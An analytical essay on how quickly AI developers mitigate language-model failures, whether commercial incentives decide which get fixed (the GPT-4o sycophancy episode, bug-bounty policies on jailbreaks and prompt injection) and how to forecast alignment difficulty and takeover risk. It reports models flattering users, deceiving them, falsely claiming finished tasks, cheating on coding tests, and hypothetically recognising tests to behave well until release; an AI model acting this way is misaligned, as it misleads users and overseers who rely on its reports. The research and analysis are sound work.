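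Several of the dates are also doubtful. For prompt injection, the index counts 873 days from documentation to enactment, ending in February 2025, when the first prohibitions in the EU's AI Act began to apply. But the Act had entered into force about six months earlier, in August 2024, and its prohibitions cover prompt injection only indirectly.

The comparisons with other industries measure the lag from a disaster, while the lag for prompt injection starts from a demonstration that hurt nobody. Wedd gives aviation a lag of about four and a half months, from the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 to the plane's worldwide grounding. For nuclear power, he counts about four months from the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 to a reactor shutdown that July. Under the paper's formula, the nuclear lag would be negative, because the report the paper lists as documentation came out in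 October 1979, after the shutdown.

The index is still a useful reminder that law and technology can move at very different speeds. In March 2026, no government could enforce a rule aimed specifically at prompt injection, 20 months after OpenAI released a model with a defence against it.

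## Whether commercial incentives decide which problems get fixed

OpenAI released a first mitigation for toxic output 16 months after researchers documented the problem, but took twice as long to release one for sycophancy. Commercial incentives may be part of the reason. The incentive hypothesis is that developers first fix the problems that customers notice and will pay to avoid, and leave until later those that are rare, hidden or harmful mainly to people other than customers. This fits much of the record but not biological misuse, where safeguards are strongest even though few customers ask for them.

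### What the hypothesis predicts

A company that cares only about profit will fix a problem if:

customers × share who notice × what each would pay to avoid it > cost of the fix + sales lost because of the fix

Suppose a chatbot has a million customers, and rude answers and subtly bad advice each do $10 of damage a year to every customer. If 80% of customers notice the rudeness, fixing it is worth up to $8 million to the company. If only 2% notice the bad advice, fixing that is worth $200,000. When each fix costs $1 million, the company will fix only the rudeness. Damage to people who are not customers adds nothing to what a fix is worth to the company, and fixing a flaw that customers enjoy loses money.

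| Problem | What customers experience | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted abuse | They notice it at once, and almost nobody wants it | Companies fix it early |
| Hallucination | They notice some errors, but also dislike a model that declines to answer | Companies work hard on it but tolerate some guessing |
| Sycophancy | They seldom notice it in a single answer, and many like it | Companies fix it late or make it worse |
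| Jailbreaks | The user wants the harmful answer, and the victims are often outsiders | Companies do little unless the answers embarrass them |
| Deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task | They notice only if they check | Companies fix the cases that make the product less useful |

The predictions for abuse, hallucination and sycophancy match the record fairly well. The prediction for jailbreaks holds for most harmful requests but not for biological ones.

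### What companies publish

Published research gives some idea of where companies direct their effort. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It uses keywords and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which it sorts into eight categories. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left research on ethics and bias largely to universities.

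The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to particular risks, and split credit for joint papers by the number of authors from each institution. By that count, companies produced about 30% of all the generative AI papers. If they produced a much lower share of the papers on a topic, that suggests they neglect it more than universities do.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Companies' share |
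|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 28 | 24 | 46% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 32% |
| Sycophancy, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 27% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 24% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 13% |

The highest and lowest shares fit the hypothesis, since hallucination makes a product less useful to paying customers, while spam and phishing mostly hurt other people. Medicine and finance fit less well, because hospitals and banks would pay for reliable systems. Companies' share of the work on sycophancy and related behaviour was close to average, so they neglected the topic no more than universities did. Both wrote very little about it, and nobody in the sample studied addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

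Papers are an imperfect measure of effort, and they do not show which problems companies fixed. Companies may not publish their most valuable or embarrassing findings. Strauss and colleagues also attribute companies' priorities partly to a long-standing concern with existential risk, which could explain research on dangers that customers never see.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to predict which kinds of safety research AI companies would neglect. They sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and asked whether each kind of work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. The largest group, 39% of the papers, covered learning from human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful. They expected companies to have little incentive to study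 model organisms, the subject of only one paper, because such work does little for a company's image and proof that the company knew about a flaw could count against it in court.

Anthropic has used model organisms to develop fixes such as inoculation prompting, which is more than its commercial incentives suggested it would do. The values of staff and company leaders, which Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out of their analysis, may explain why.

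### Which failures vendors want to hear about

Many software companies invite outsiders to report security flaws, and some pay for the reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for such reports and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded certain failures.

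| Failure | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model or its design) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to hear about threats to their customers' data and their own intellectual property. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents linked to these vendors, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content.

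Still, a company can exclude a failure from its bounty programme and work hard on it elsewhere. Hallucination is the clearest example, since companies publish a lot of research on it. Vendors often explained an exclusion by saying the behaviour was expected, hard to reproduce or impossible to patch. Google said a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. These reasons suggest that technical difficulty, as well as money, shaped the policies.

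The policies also lagged behind research and reported incidents. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Public reports of AI incidents go back to at least 2012, but no policy mentioned AI until December 2018, when Tripadvisor's excluded the company's AI product.

The lag was shorter for attacks on language models, but some of the dates are doubtful. Piao and colleagues say Asana accepted reports of prompt injection in 2020, two years before Willison named the attack. Vendors may also fix AI flaws under policies that don't mention AI, as Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did when it patched a prompt injection flaw.

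### How user feedback made GPT-4o more sycophantic

The sycophancy episode of April 2025 shows how a commercial incentive can make a known problem worse. One researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy by 2022. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues studied five chat assistants in 2023 and found that they matched users' views, conceded factual points and repeated users' mistakes. The study also found that people sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. A developer that trained a model on users' approval therefore had good reason to expect more sycophancy.

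By early 2025, OpenAI's product team was paying close attention to how many people returned to ChatGPT each day or week. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that in March, company leaders began receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

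In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers on a weighted mix of reward signals, and the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

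An invented example shows how a modest change in the weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.1 to 6.9. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

OpenAI's automated tests of a ChatGPT update generally looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people liked its answers and were more likely to come back each day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off, and some employees set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so there was no test score to support these doubts. Managers gave more weight to the user data and launched the update.

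OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users quickly complained about absurd flattery. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

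The rollback only partly solved the problem. The restored version dated from March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as "too sycophant-y". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the March version to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases do not show how much sycophancy contributed to each crisis, and the April update was live for only a few days.

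GPT-5, released in August, was less validating and more likely to challenge delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could still miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found that it did significantly better in simulated crises.

Some users complained that the new model was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the model was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Publicity had made OpenAI act against sycophancy, but the company still had a commercial reason to please its users.

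Other research from 2025 suggests sycophancy was widespread. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Participants trusted the sycophantic models more but became less willing to repair conflicts with other people. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%.

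These figures do not show a trend, because researchers define sycophancy differently, as *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out. For example, affirming a bad decision is a different behaviour from abandoning the correct answer to a sum.

The hypothesis needs refining in this case because customers can like each flattering answer and still object to a model that flatters everyone. Ratings of single answers measure only whether customers like those answers, so a company that relies on them may learn about the objection from the news. Sycophancy may still be hard to fix at that point. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing it would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

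### Easy problems and profitable ones

Developers may fix some problems first because they are easy, even if the motive looks commercial. Unprompted abuse was bad for business, but a classifier could also detect it fairly reliably. Looking at problems that are easy but unprofitable to fix, or hard but profitable, helps separate the two explanations.

| | Strong commercial incentive | Weak or opposing incentive |
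|---|---|---|
| **Easier** | Unprompted abuse: now very rare | Testing for sycophancy: absent from OpenAI's launch process until after April 2025 |
| **Harder** | Hallucination and cheating on coding tests: reduced or resisted, but persistent | Jailbreaks for biological misuse: costlier than before, but still possible |

Hallucination has persisted despite a strong commercial incentive to fix it. Reliable answers would open up markets in medicine and law, but leading models still make many errors on hard questions. Cheating on coding tests has also persisted, although companies want to stop it because it makes their agents less useful (Gleave, 2025, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*).

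Developers can also neglect a safety measure that is easy to adopt, as happened with testing for sycophancy. Anthropic had a test about three years before OpenAI's failed update, so OpenAI could have built one too, but it hurried to do so only after the public complaints. Incentives therefore seem to influence which problems developers try to fix, although difficulty limits how far they succeed.

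### Protection against biological misuse

Developers do not seem to fix only the problems that customers pay to avoid. The UK's AI Security Institute needed 30 times as long to jailbreak one model for biological requests as for other harmful ones, yet few customers would pay extra for a chatbot that refuses to help make a pathogen. The safeguards use computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientists, and most of the people they protect are not customers.

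Liability is one possible explanation, because a company could face enormous claims after an attack. But fear of lawsuits can also discourage a company from looking for flaws, as Delaney and colleagues noted about model organisms. Regulation may also contribute. The EU's AI Act requires developers of some general-purpose models to evaluate them, and companies may have prepared for such rules before they applied. Even so, requiring a fix does not make a hard problem easier to solve. China's draft AI rules of 2023 required generated content to be "true and accurate", but the final version left this out, probably because no developer could comply.

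Developers' own commitments may matter more than commercial incentives. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies for responding to dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, while its tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. Ordinary customers encounter hallucination far more often than biological misuse, so their complaints are unlikely to explain this choice. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch.

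A defender of the hypothesis could answer that preventing a catastrophe is also good business. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in late 2025. If a biological attack could destroy the company, removing even a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of one would be worth about $50 million a year to its owners. Self-interest is then a plausible motive, but the defender can no longer claim that companies will put off work on rare harms to outsiders. And if any safety work counts as protecting the company's reputation, the hypothesis no longer predicts which problems will get fixed.

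### Shah on severe and clearly real problems

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a more optimistic argument in an online discussion before ChatGPT. He thought that whether people neglect a problem depends on how bad it would be and how compelling the evidence is. For example, companies deploy biased systems because they judge the harm to be smaller than the benefit, even though they don't believe bias has been solved. He thought long-term dangers from AI would be much worse but were not yet clearly real. He expected that if they were real, better evidence would appear and people would then take them seriously.

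Biological misuse fits this argument fairly well. Developers strengthened their safeguards as tests began to show that models could help non-experts. Gleave reported that non-experts using Claude Opus 4.5 got almost twice as far through a relevant laboratory procedure as with internet access alone.

Others in the discussion doubted that the evidence would arrive in time or persuade everyone who needed to see it. A model that recognises a test could behave well until its release, and a few unconvinced developers might be enough to cause a disaster. Critics also expected people who had ignored the existing evidence to ignore new evidence. Shah replied that the existing evidence was not good, so people's reaction to it was a poor guide to how they would react to stronger evidence.

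The GPT-4o episode shows a practical weakness in Shah's argument. OpenAI's testers saw warning signs before the launch, but the company gave more weight to favourable user data. Evidence of a severe problem has to reach the people who decide on a launch before the harm occurs, and in a form they trust. Competition can make this harder by giving those people a reason to prefer reassuring data.

### Gleave on what buyers cannot see

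Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, thinks customers would reward some kinds of safety if they could compare products. He said many people would accept a slightly less capable model if it did not lie about finishing a task, but they cannot see how models differ in this kind of honesty.

Suppose honest reporting adds $2 a month per customer to a developer's cost of providing a coding agent, and buyers value it at $5 a month. If buyers can recognise the honest agent, its developer can charge $3 more than a competitor whose agent is less honest, and earn an extra $1. If they can't, both agents sell for the same price and the honest developer earns $2 less per customer, which puts it at a disadvantage even though buyers want honest reporting.

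Public comparisons of AI models could change which problems developers fix. The AA-Omniscience benchmark lets buyers compare models' factual errors, and the best scores have risen sharply since it began. The benchmark may have encouraged developers to improve their models, but they also had other reasons. Comparisons would help least with biological misuse, because most of the people at risk are not choosing which chatbot to buy.

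Gleave also wants researchers to develop safety methods that make models better products. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, although no law requires it, because a model trained without it would be at a disadvantage. The GPT-4o episode shows the limit of this strategy, since human feedback can also teach a model to flatter.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers would need separate measures of incentive, difficulty and effort. Developers could publish how many staff and how much computing power they devote to each problem, and which test results have delayed a launch. The August 2026 experiment with automated researchers is a starting point for measuring difficulty, because the agents did much better on some failures than on others. If developers had fixed mainly the failures on which the agents did best, difficulty would be the better explanation.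 Incentives would be the better explanation if developers had fixed the failures that drove customers away, regardless of how well the agents did on them.

A change in incentives that leaves the technical problem the same would be even more informative. Suppose someone starts a public ranking of how often coding agents falsely claim to have finished a task. Researchers could compare that problem with a similar one that has no ranking:

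effect of the ranking = fall in the ranked problem − fall in the unranked problem

If false claims fall from 10% to 4% of tasks while the unranked problem falls from 10% to 8%, the ranking accounts for 4 points of the 6-point drop in false claims, provided the two problems would otherwise have improved equally. The same method could test a new liability law by comparing companies it covers with companies it does not. For sycophancy, researchers could compare products whose developers train on user ratings with those whose developers do not.

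## What the record implies for forecasts of alignment difficulty

In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer reports that the new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. Other people who have followed the same record still put the risk of catastrophe at 25% or higher. They disagree largely about how well current models' behaviour predicts that of far more capable ones.

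### Dalrymple's change of mind

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, changed his view twice, as he and Vals describe in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*. In 2012 he was not worried, because he thought advanced minds would naturally tend towards good values. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and he realised that a machine might become strategically dangerous without becoming wise.

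He changed his mind again because of language models. He thinks pretraining on human literature puts them "in the right basin", meaning close enough to good values that further self-improvement will probably bring them closer. He still considers a 5–8% risk unacceptable.

In *Is there a natural abstraction of good*, Gabriel Alfour and David Dalrymple (davidad) debate the evidence that AIs learn human moral concepts as they become more capable. Dalrymple argues that the most efficient way for an AI to gain strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones. He admits that models in 2026 often try to deceive their users, but compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation and still makes mistakes in an exam. He doesn't think existing benchmarks measure this moral understanding well. His confidence grew out of talking to the models, which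 he accepts should make some readers suspicious. Alfour objects that people who spend many hours with a source that isn't tied to checkable facts gradually adjust their judgement to it.

Taking the middle of each range, Dalrymple's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 45% to 6.5%, so the odds fell from about 0.82 to 0.07. That change is justified only if his observations were about 12 times as likely in a world where AI does not cause extinction as in one where it does. Private conversations are weak evidence for an update that large. The claim that pretraining teaches models a lot about human values has much better support, but it only concerns what models understand. One critic doubted that anyone could have enough evidence that the good behaviour of today's models would continue after a paradigm shift.

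### Estimates of different things

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, gives similar-looking numbers for something quite different, the risk of an AI takeover under five plans that range from strong political will to almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt puts the risk at 7% under Plan A, which requires international coordination and heavy investment in safety, and at 75% under Plan E. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company has limited computing power to spend on reducing the risk. He gives such a wide range because risk seems to him "very elastic to how much people try".

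Greenblatt's 7% is the risk if the world follows Plan A, not a forecast of the overall risk. If someone thought the world had a 10% chance of following Plan A and a 90% chance of following Plan E, where the risk is 75%, the overall risk would be 0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 75%, or about 68%. Dalrymple's 5–8% assumes no more progress on alignment, while Greenblatt's 7% assumes an enormous effort, so they disagree a great deal about how hard the problem is.

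In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for people who work on existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who think the risk is small are less likely to attend such a meeting, so the result doesn't represent AI researchers in general. One attendee put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they did not think would necessarily be bad.

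| Source of the estimate | Event | Probability | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, January 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 5–8% | No further progress on alignment |
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | AI takeover | 7% to 75% | Depends on political will and effort |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None stated |
| Meeting attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% (median) | None stated |

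Estimates like these caused a public panic in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post drew more than 110 million views, and that people were shocked that researchers gave odds of 10%, 20% or far higher. Such a number is hard to interpret without knowing which event it refers to and what assumptions it rests on.

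Forecasters can also break the catastrophe into stages and multiply their probabilities. One online essay puts the risk of extinction from misalignment at 2.6% this way. Its author gives, for example, a 60% chance that people would shut AI down after a near miss. Multiplying lowers the total quickly, since five stages with an 80% chance each give only 33%. But each probability has to take the earlier failures into account, as the author says his do. If alignment has failed, developers have probably also missed or ignored warnings, which makes a timely shutdown less likely.

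None of these numbers directly measures how hard alignment is. The February organisers asked about risk, timelines and priorities, but attendees' memos showed disagreement about how well alignment was going. Bates says in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the best early way to tell low-risk worlds from high-risk ones is the probability that alignment turns out to be easy. A survey that asked for that probability separately would show whether people disagree about the technical problem or about how governments and companies will respond to it.

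### Olah's scale of difficulty

In 2023, Chris Olah of Anthropic proposed a scale for the difficulty of the technical alignment problem, with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the open mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Olah drew curves over the scale to show how likely different groups consider each level of difficulty.

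He did not define the marks precisely, and people read them in at least two ways. Some take them as amounts of work, so that a steam-engine problem needs about as much effort as developing the steam engine did. Others take them as kinds of work. One reader, in a discussion of *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, took the steam-engine level to mean that alignment methods keep working all the way to superintelligence, and that progress is slow enough for people to test them beforehand.

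In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger places alignment at the trivial or steam-engine level of the scale if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, and he expects them to succeed in that case. He thinks the Apollo level is still very possible, because little evidence so far has ruled it out, and he is somewhat sceptical that alignment is at the P versus NP level.

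Even if alignment is only as hard as making steam engines safe, it could be very dangerous. Engineers built useful engines long before they built safe ones, and for decades boilers exploded and killed people. Society could survive those accidents and learn from them, which may not be true of an accident with a superintelligence. The post on the steam engine disputes Hubinger's optimism for a related reason. It argues that governments and AI developers would fail even at this level of difficulty unless they took extinction more seriously.

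Researchers can make progress without knowing how hard alignment is. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a more detailed version of Olah's idea, describes research as addressing one scenario after another, with each advance raising the chance of a good outcome. A method that works only if alignment is fairly easy is still useful, as long as nobody assumes it would work at every level of difficulty.

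### Counting person-years

Dearnaley tried to quantify the scale in his 2026 survey. He estimated how many years of full-time work each reference project took, and compared each project's state after a given amount of work with the state of AI safety today.

| Project | Person-years | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 15,000–30,000 | Safety work only, from about 1700 to 1900 |
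| Apollo | About 3.5 million | All the rocketry that led up to the Moon landings, and the programme itself |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far, perhaps 6,000–60,000 in total | Mathematicians' work over 55 years |
| AI safety | 3,600–27,000 so far | Safety and alignment work since 2001 |

The geometric mean of the range for effort on AI safety so far is about 10,000 person-years. By Dearnaley's count, steam engine safety reached that total in the 1880s, when engineers were nearly finished. Rocketry reached it around 1950, when engineers were still learning from captured German V-2 missiles and a Moon landing seemed generations away. Dearnaley thinks AI safety is less advanced than steam engine safety was after that much work but more advanced than rocketry was, so he places the difficulty of alignment between the two.

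Dearnaley guesses that alignment work is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if one leaves out detailed work that AI might take over. The field has been growing by about 20% a year. At that rate, the total work done will be 2.5 times as large in five years, or 25% to 50% of what is needed, depending on which estimate one starts from. If growth rose to 50% a year, the total would quadruple, reaching 40% or 80%. Dearnaley hopes AI will take at least five years to match people in general ability, so by his numbers the work will probably not be finished in time.

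The inputs are weak. Dearnaley says he got most of them from language models. For the work done on AI safety, one of Claude's ranges was 5,300–8,700 person-years, while one of ChatGPT's was 12,000–26,000. He could not find a clear reason for the gap and wondered whether one of the models was deliberately doing a bad job, so he combined the lowest and highest figures from all the estimates.

The steam engine total is also hard to reconcile with its parts. One entry gives 500 to 1,500 boiler inspectors over 45 years, or 22,500 to 67,500 person-years if those numbers applied throughout. That is up to twice the top of the range for the whole project, so the total makes sense only if there were far fewer inspectors for much of that time.

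A bigger problem is that the Apollo figure covers all of rocketry, while the steam engine figure covers only safety. Dearnaley says he could not easily separate safety from the rest of the engineering. But if just 1% of the work on rockets went to safety, that would be 35,000 person-years, and the gap between the two projects would almost disappear.

Dearnaley's 10% figure can't serve as independent support for his conclusion either, because it rests on what he calls a gut feeling about the field's progress. If 10,000 person-years are 10% of the job, the whole job takes 100,000, which falls between steam engine safety and Apollo, but that placement depends on the 10% estimate. With the full ranges for work done and share completed, the total could be anywhere from 18,000 to 270,000 person-years.

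Effort may be the wrong measure of a problem's difficulty, as P versus NP illustrates. Mathematicians have put fewer person-years into it than engineers put into steam engine safety, but hiring a million more mathematicians might not solve it. If alignment also needs a fundamentally new idea, much of the work so far may have been exploration that brought a solution no closer. Dearnaley doubts that alignment is like this, because safety in most fields comes from adding many layers of precautions, but he cannot rule it out.

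### Why past success may say little

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much the record should change someone's mind. Suppose there are two possibilities: an easy world, in which current methods will keep working, and a hard world, in which they will fail on systems much more capable than people. Then:

odds of an easy world after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence in an easy world ÷ its probability in a hard world)

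Someone who thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard starts with odds of 1. Recent years have brought progress, such as the fall in unprompted abuse and in blackmail during tests. If this progress had a probability of 0.9 in a world where alignment is easy and 0.6 in one where it is hard, the odds that it is easy rise to 1.5, which raises the probability from 50% to only 60%.

The update is small because we would expect current models to look much the same in both worlds. Two independent pieces of evidence of this strength would raise the belief to 69%, and about six would match Dalrymple's factor of 12. But the successes on a long list may not be independent. Ten fixes that all worked because people could read the model's reasoning are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

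A lack of progress would have been more informative. With the same numbers, it had a probability of 0.1 in an easy world and 0.4 in a hard one, so it would have cut the belief in an easy world from 50% to 20%. Pessimists should therefore give the record some weight, since it could have turned out much worse.

The table shows how three people with different starting beliefs should respond to each kind of evidence. The last column is for an observation with a probability of 0.7 in an easy world and 0.1 in a hard one.

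| Belief in an easy world at the start | After the progress seen so far | If there had been no progress | After a more discriminating success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 6% | 64% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 88% |
| 80% | 86% | 50% | 97% |

After taking the progress so far into account, the first and last person still disagree almost as much as they did at the start. This may be why people who agree on what happened can still give very different forecasts. The probabilities are invented, and an optimist could argue that 0.6 is too high a probability for this progress in a world where alignment is hard. Many researchers in the 2010s did not expect models to understand human intentions this well, so they might have chosen a much lower number.

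A better test of how hard alignment is would have people oversee a model on questions they could not judge at the time but could check later. The model might produce mathematical arguments beyond its overseers' ability, and a formal proof could later settle which were correct. If the overseers' methods reliably caught deliberate errors, that would be much stronger evidence against alignment being hard than another good score on a test people already understand. The evidence would be stronger still if the same methods worked on the next kind of system without being redesigned.

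Developers could also say in advance what results would count against their approach. Anthropic has described a plan in which developers audit a model during training and, if they find misalignment, return to an earlier stage and try again. If they keep failing in consistent ways, they change plans and try to explain why alignment does not seem tractable. Several such failures on systems near human ability would be good evidence that alignment is hard, provided the developers published them.

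### Mitigation lag and capability growth

A forecast also has to allow for how much AI systems change while people work on a fix. Five well-known problems with language models took between 16 and 32 months to get a first mitigation in a product, so 24 months is a reasonable round figure. If models' time horizon (the length of task they can complete) doubles at a steady rate, then:

growth during the lag = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

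Estimates of the doubling time have been falling. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at 8 months for cyber tasks in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, according to its 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The institute calculated 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, or 4 months with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included.

| Doubling time | Growth over a 24-month lag | Growth over a 12-month lag |
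|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 7 months | 11-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 4.7 months | 34-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 8-fold |

In the institute's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with an 80% success rate. Tasks 11 times as long would take an expert about three hours, and tasks 64 times as long would take about 17 hours. A safeguard developers began designing for Sonnet 4.5 could therefore arrive when models were doing a very different kind of work. If the doubling time halves from 8 months to 4, developers have to halve the lag in delivering safeguards to stay in the same position.

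But a 64-fold increase in task length does not make a model 64 times as dangerous. AISI calls these time horizons inexact predictors even of performance, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. Its figures for long tasks depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and newer models completed nearly all of them. AISI also limited how much text each model could process, so its results understate what the models can do. Its separate simulations of longer attacks used small networks with no active defences, so success there may not carry over to a well-defended company.

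Risk also depends on whether a model tries to do harm, what it has access to, and how well its safeguards work. A model that can work for a week without help may be quite safe if it has good values and no access to anything important, while a model that can work for only a few minutes could still leak a dangerous file. Risk may also stay low for a long time and then jump when models reach a particular ability, which no one could predict from an average growth rate.

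Developers also update old safeguards during the lag, as they design new ones. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested found promising fixes for known failures within 48 hours. If that speed carries over to products, future lags could be much shorter than past ones, though it helps less with failures that nobody has documented yet.

### Extrapolating past human ability

Every forecast based on the record assumes that some pattern will continue, and that assumption is weakest once AI systems become more capable than the people who oversee them. Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt all expect alignment to get much harder at that point. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the safety tax will peak with mildly to moderately superintelligent systems, which would also put the hardest work in the future.

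Dearnaley is less worried that superintelligence will need completely different methods. He argues that a simple mechanism can motivate even a mind that fully understands it. For example, he knows that evolved hormones such as oxytocin make him care about his family, and he has no wish to resist their effect. In his view, a superintelligence with good enough values would help people improve those values.

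Dearnaley's example also supports the pessimists. He says he is strongly attached to the things evolution made rewarding, such as family life, but only weakly to evolution's "goal" of having as many descendants as possible. He considered becoming a sperm donor but never got around to it. If training works the same way, a superintelligence could remain loyal to some stand-in for human welfare while caring little about human welfare itself. Dearnaley accepts that developers would have to do better than evolution did, and that they would struggle to tell a helpful superintelligence from a misaligned one because the misaligned one would try to mislead them.

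Optimists reply that change has been gradual, so researchers can align one generation of models at a time. Gradual change is a good reason to expect the next model to resemble the current one. But there will still be a first system that could take control if it tried, and researchers will have tested their alignment methods only on systems that could not. Gradual progress makes the difference between that system and earlier ones smaller, but does not remove it.

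Small steps can also add up to a large risk. If alignment carries over from each generation to the next with a probability of 95%, and the steps are independent, the chance that it survives ten generations is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. If developers caught and corrected half the failures in the 95% case, the chance of getting through all ten generations would rise to about 78%. If they caught a smaller share as the models became more capable, most of the risk would come in the last few generations, for which the record so far offers the least guidance.
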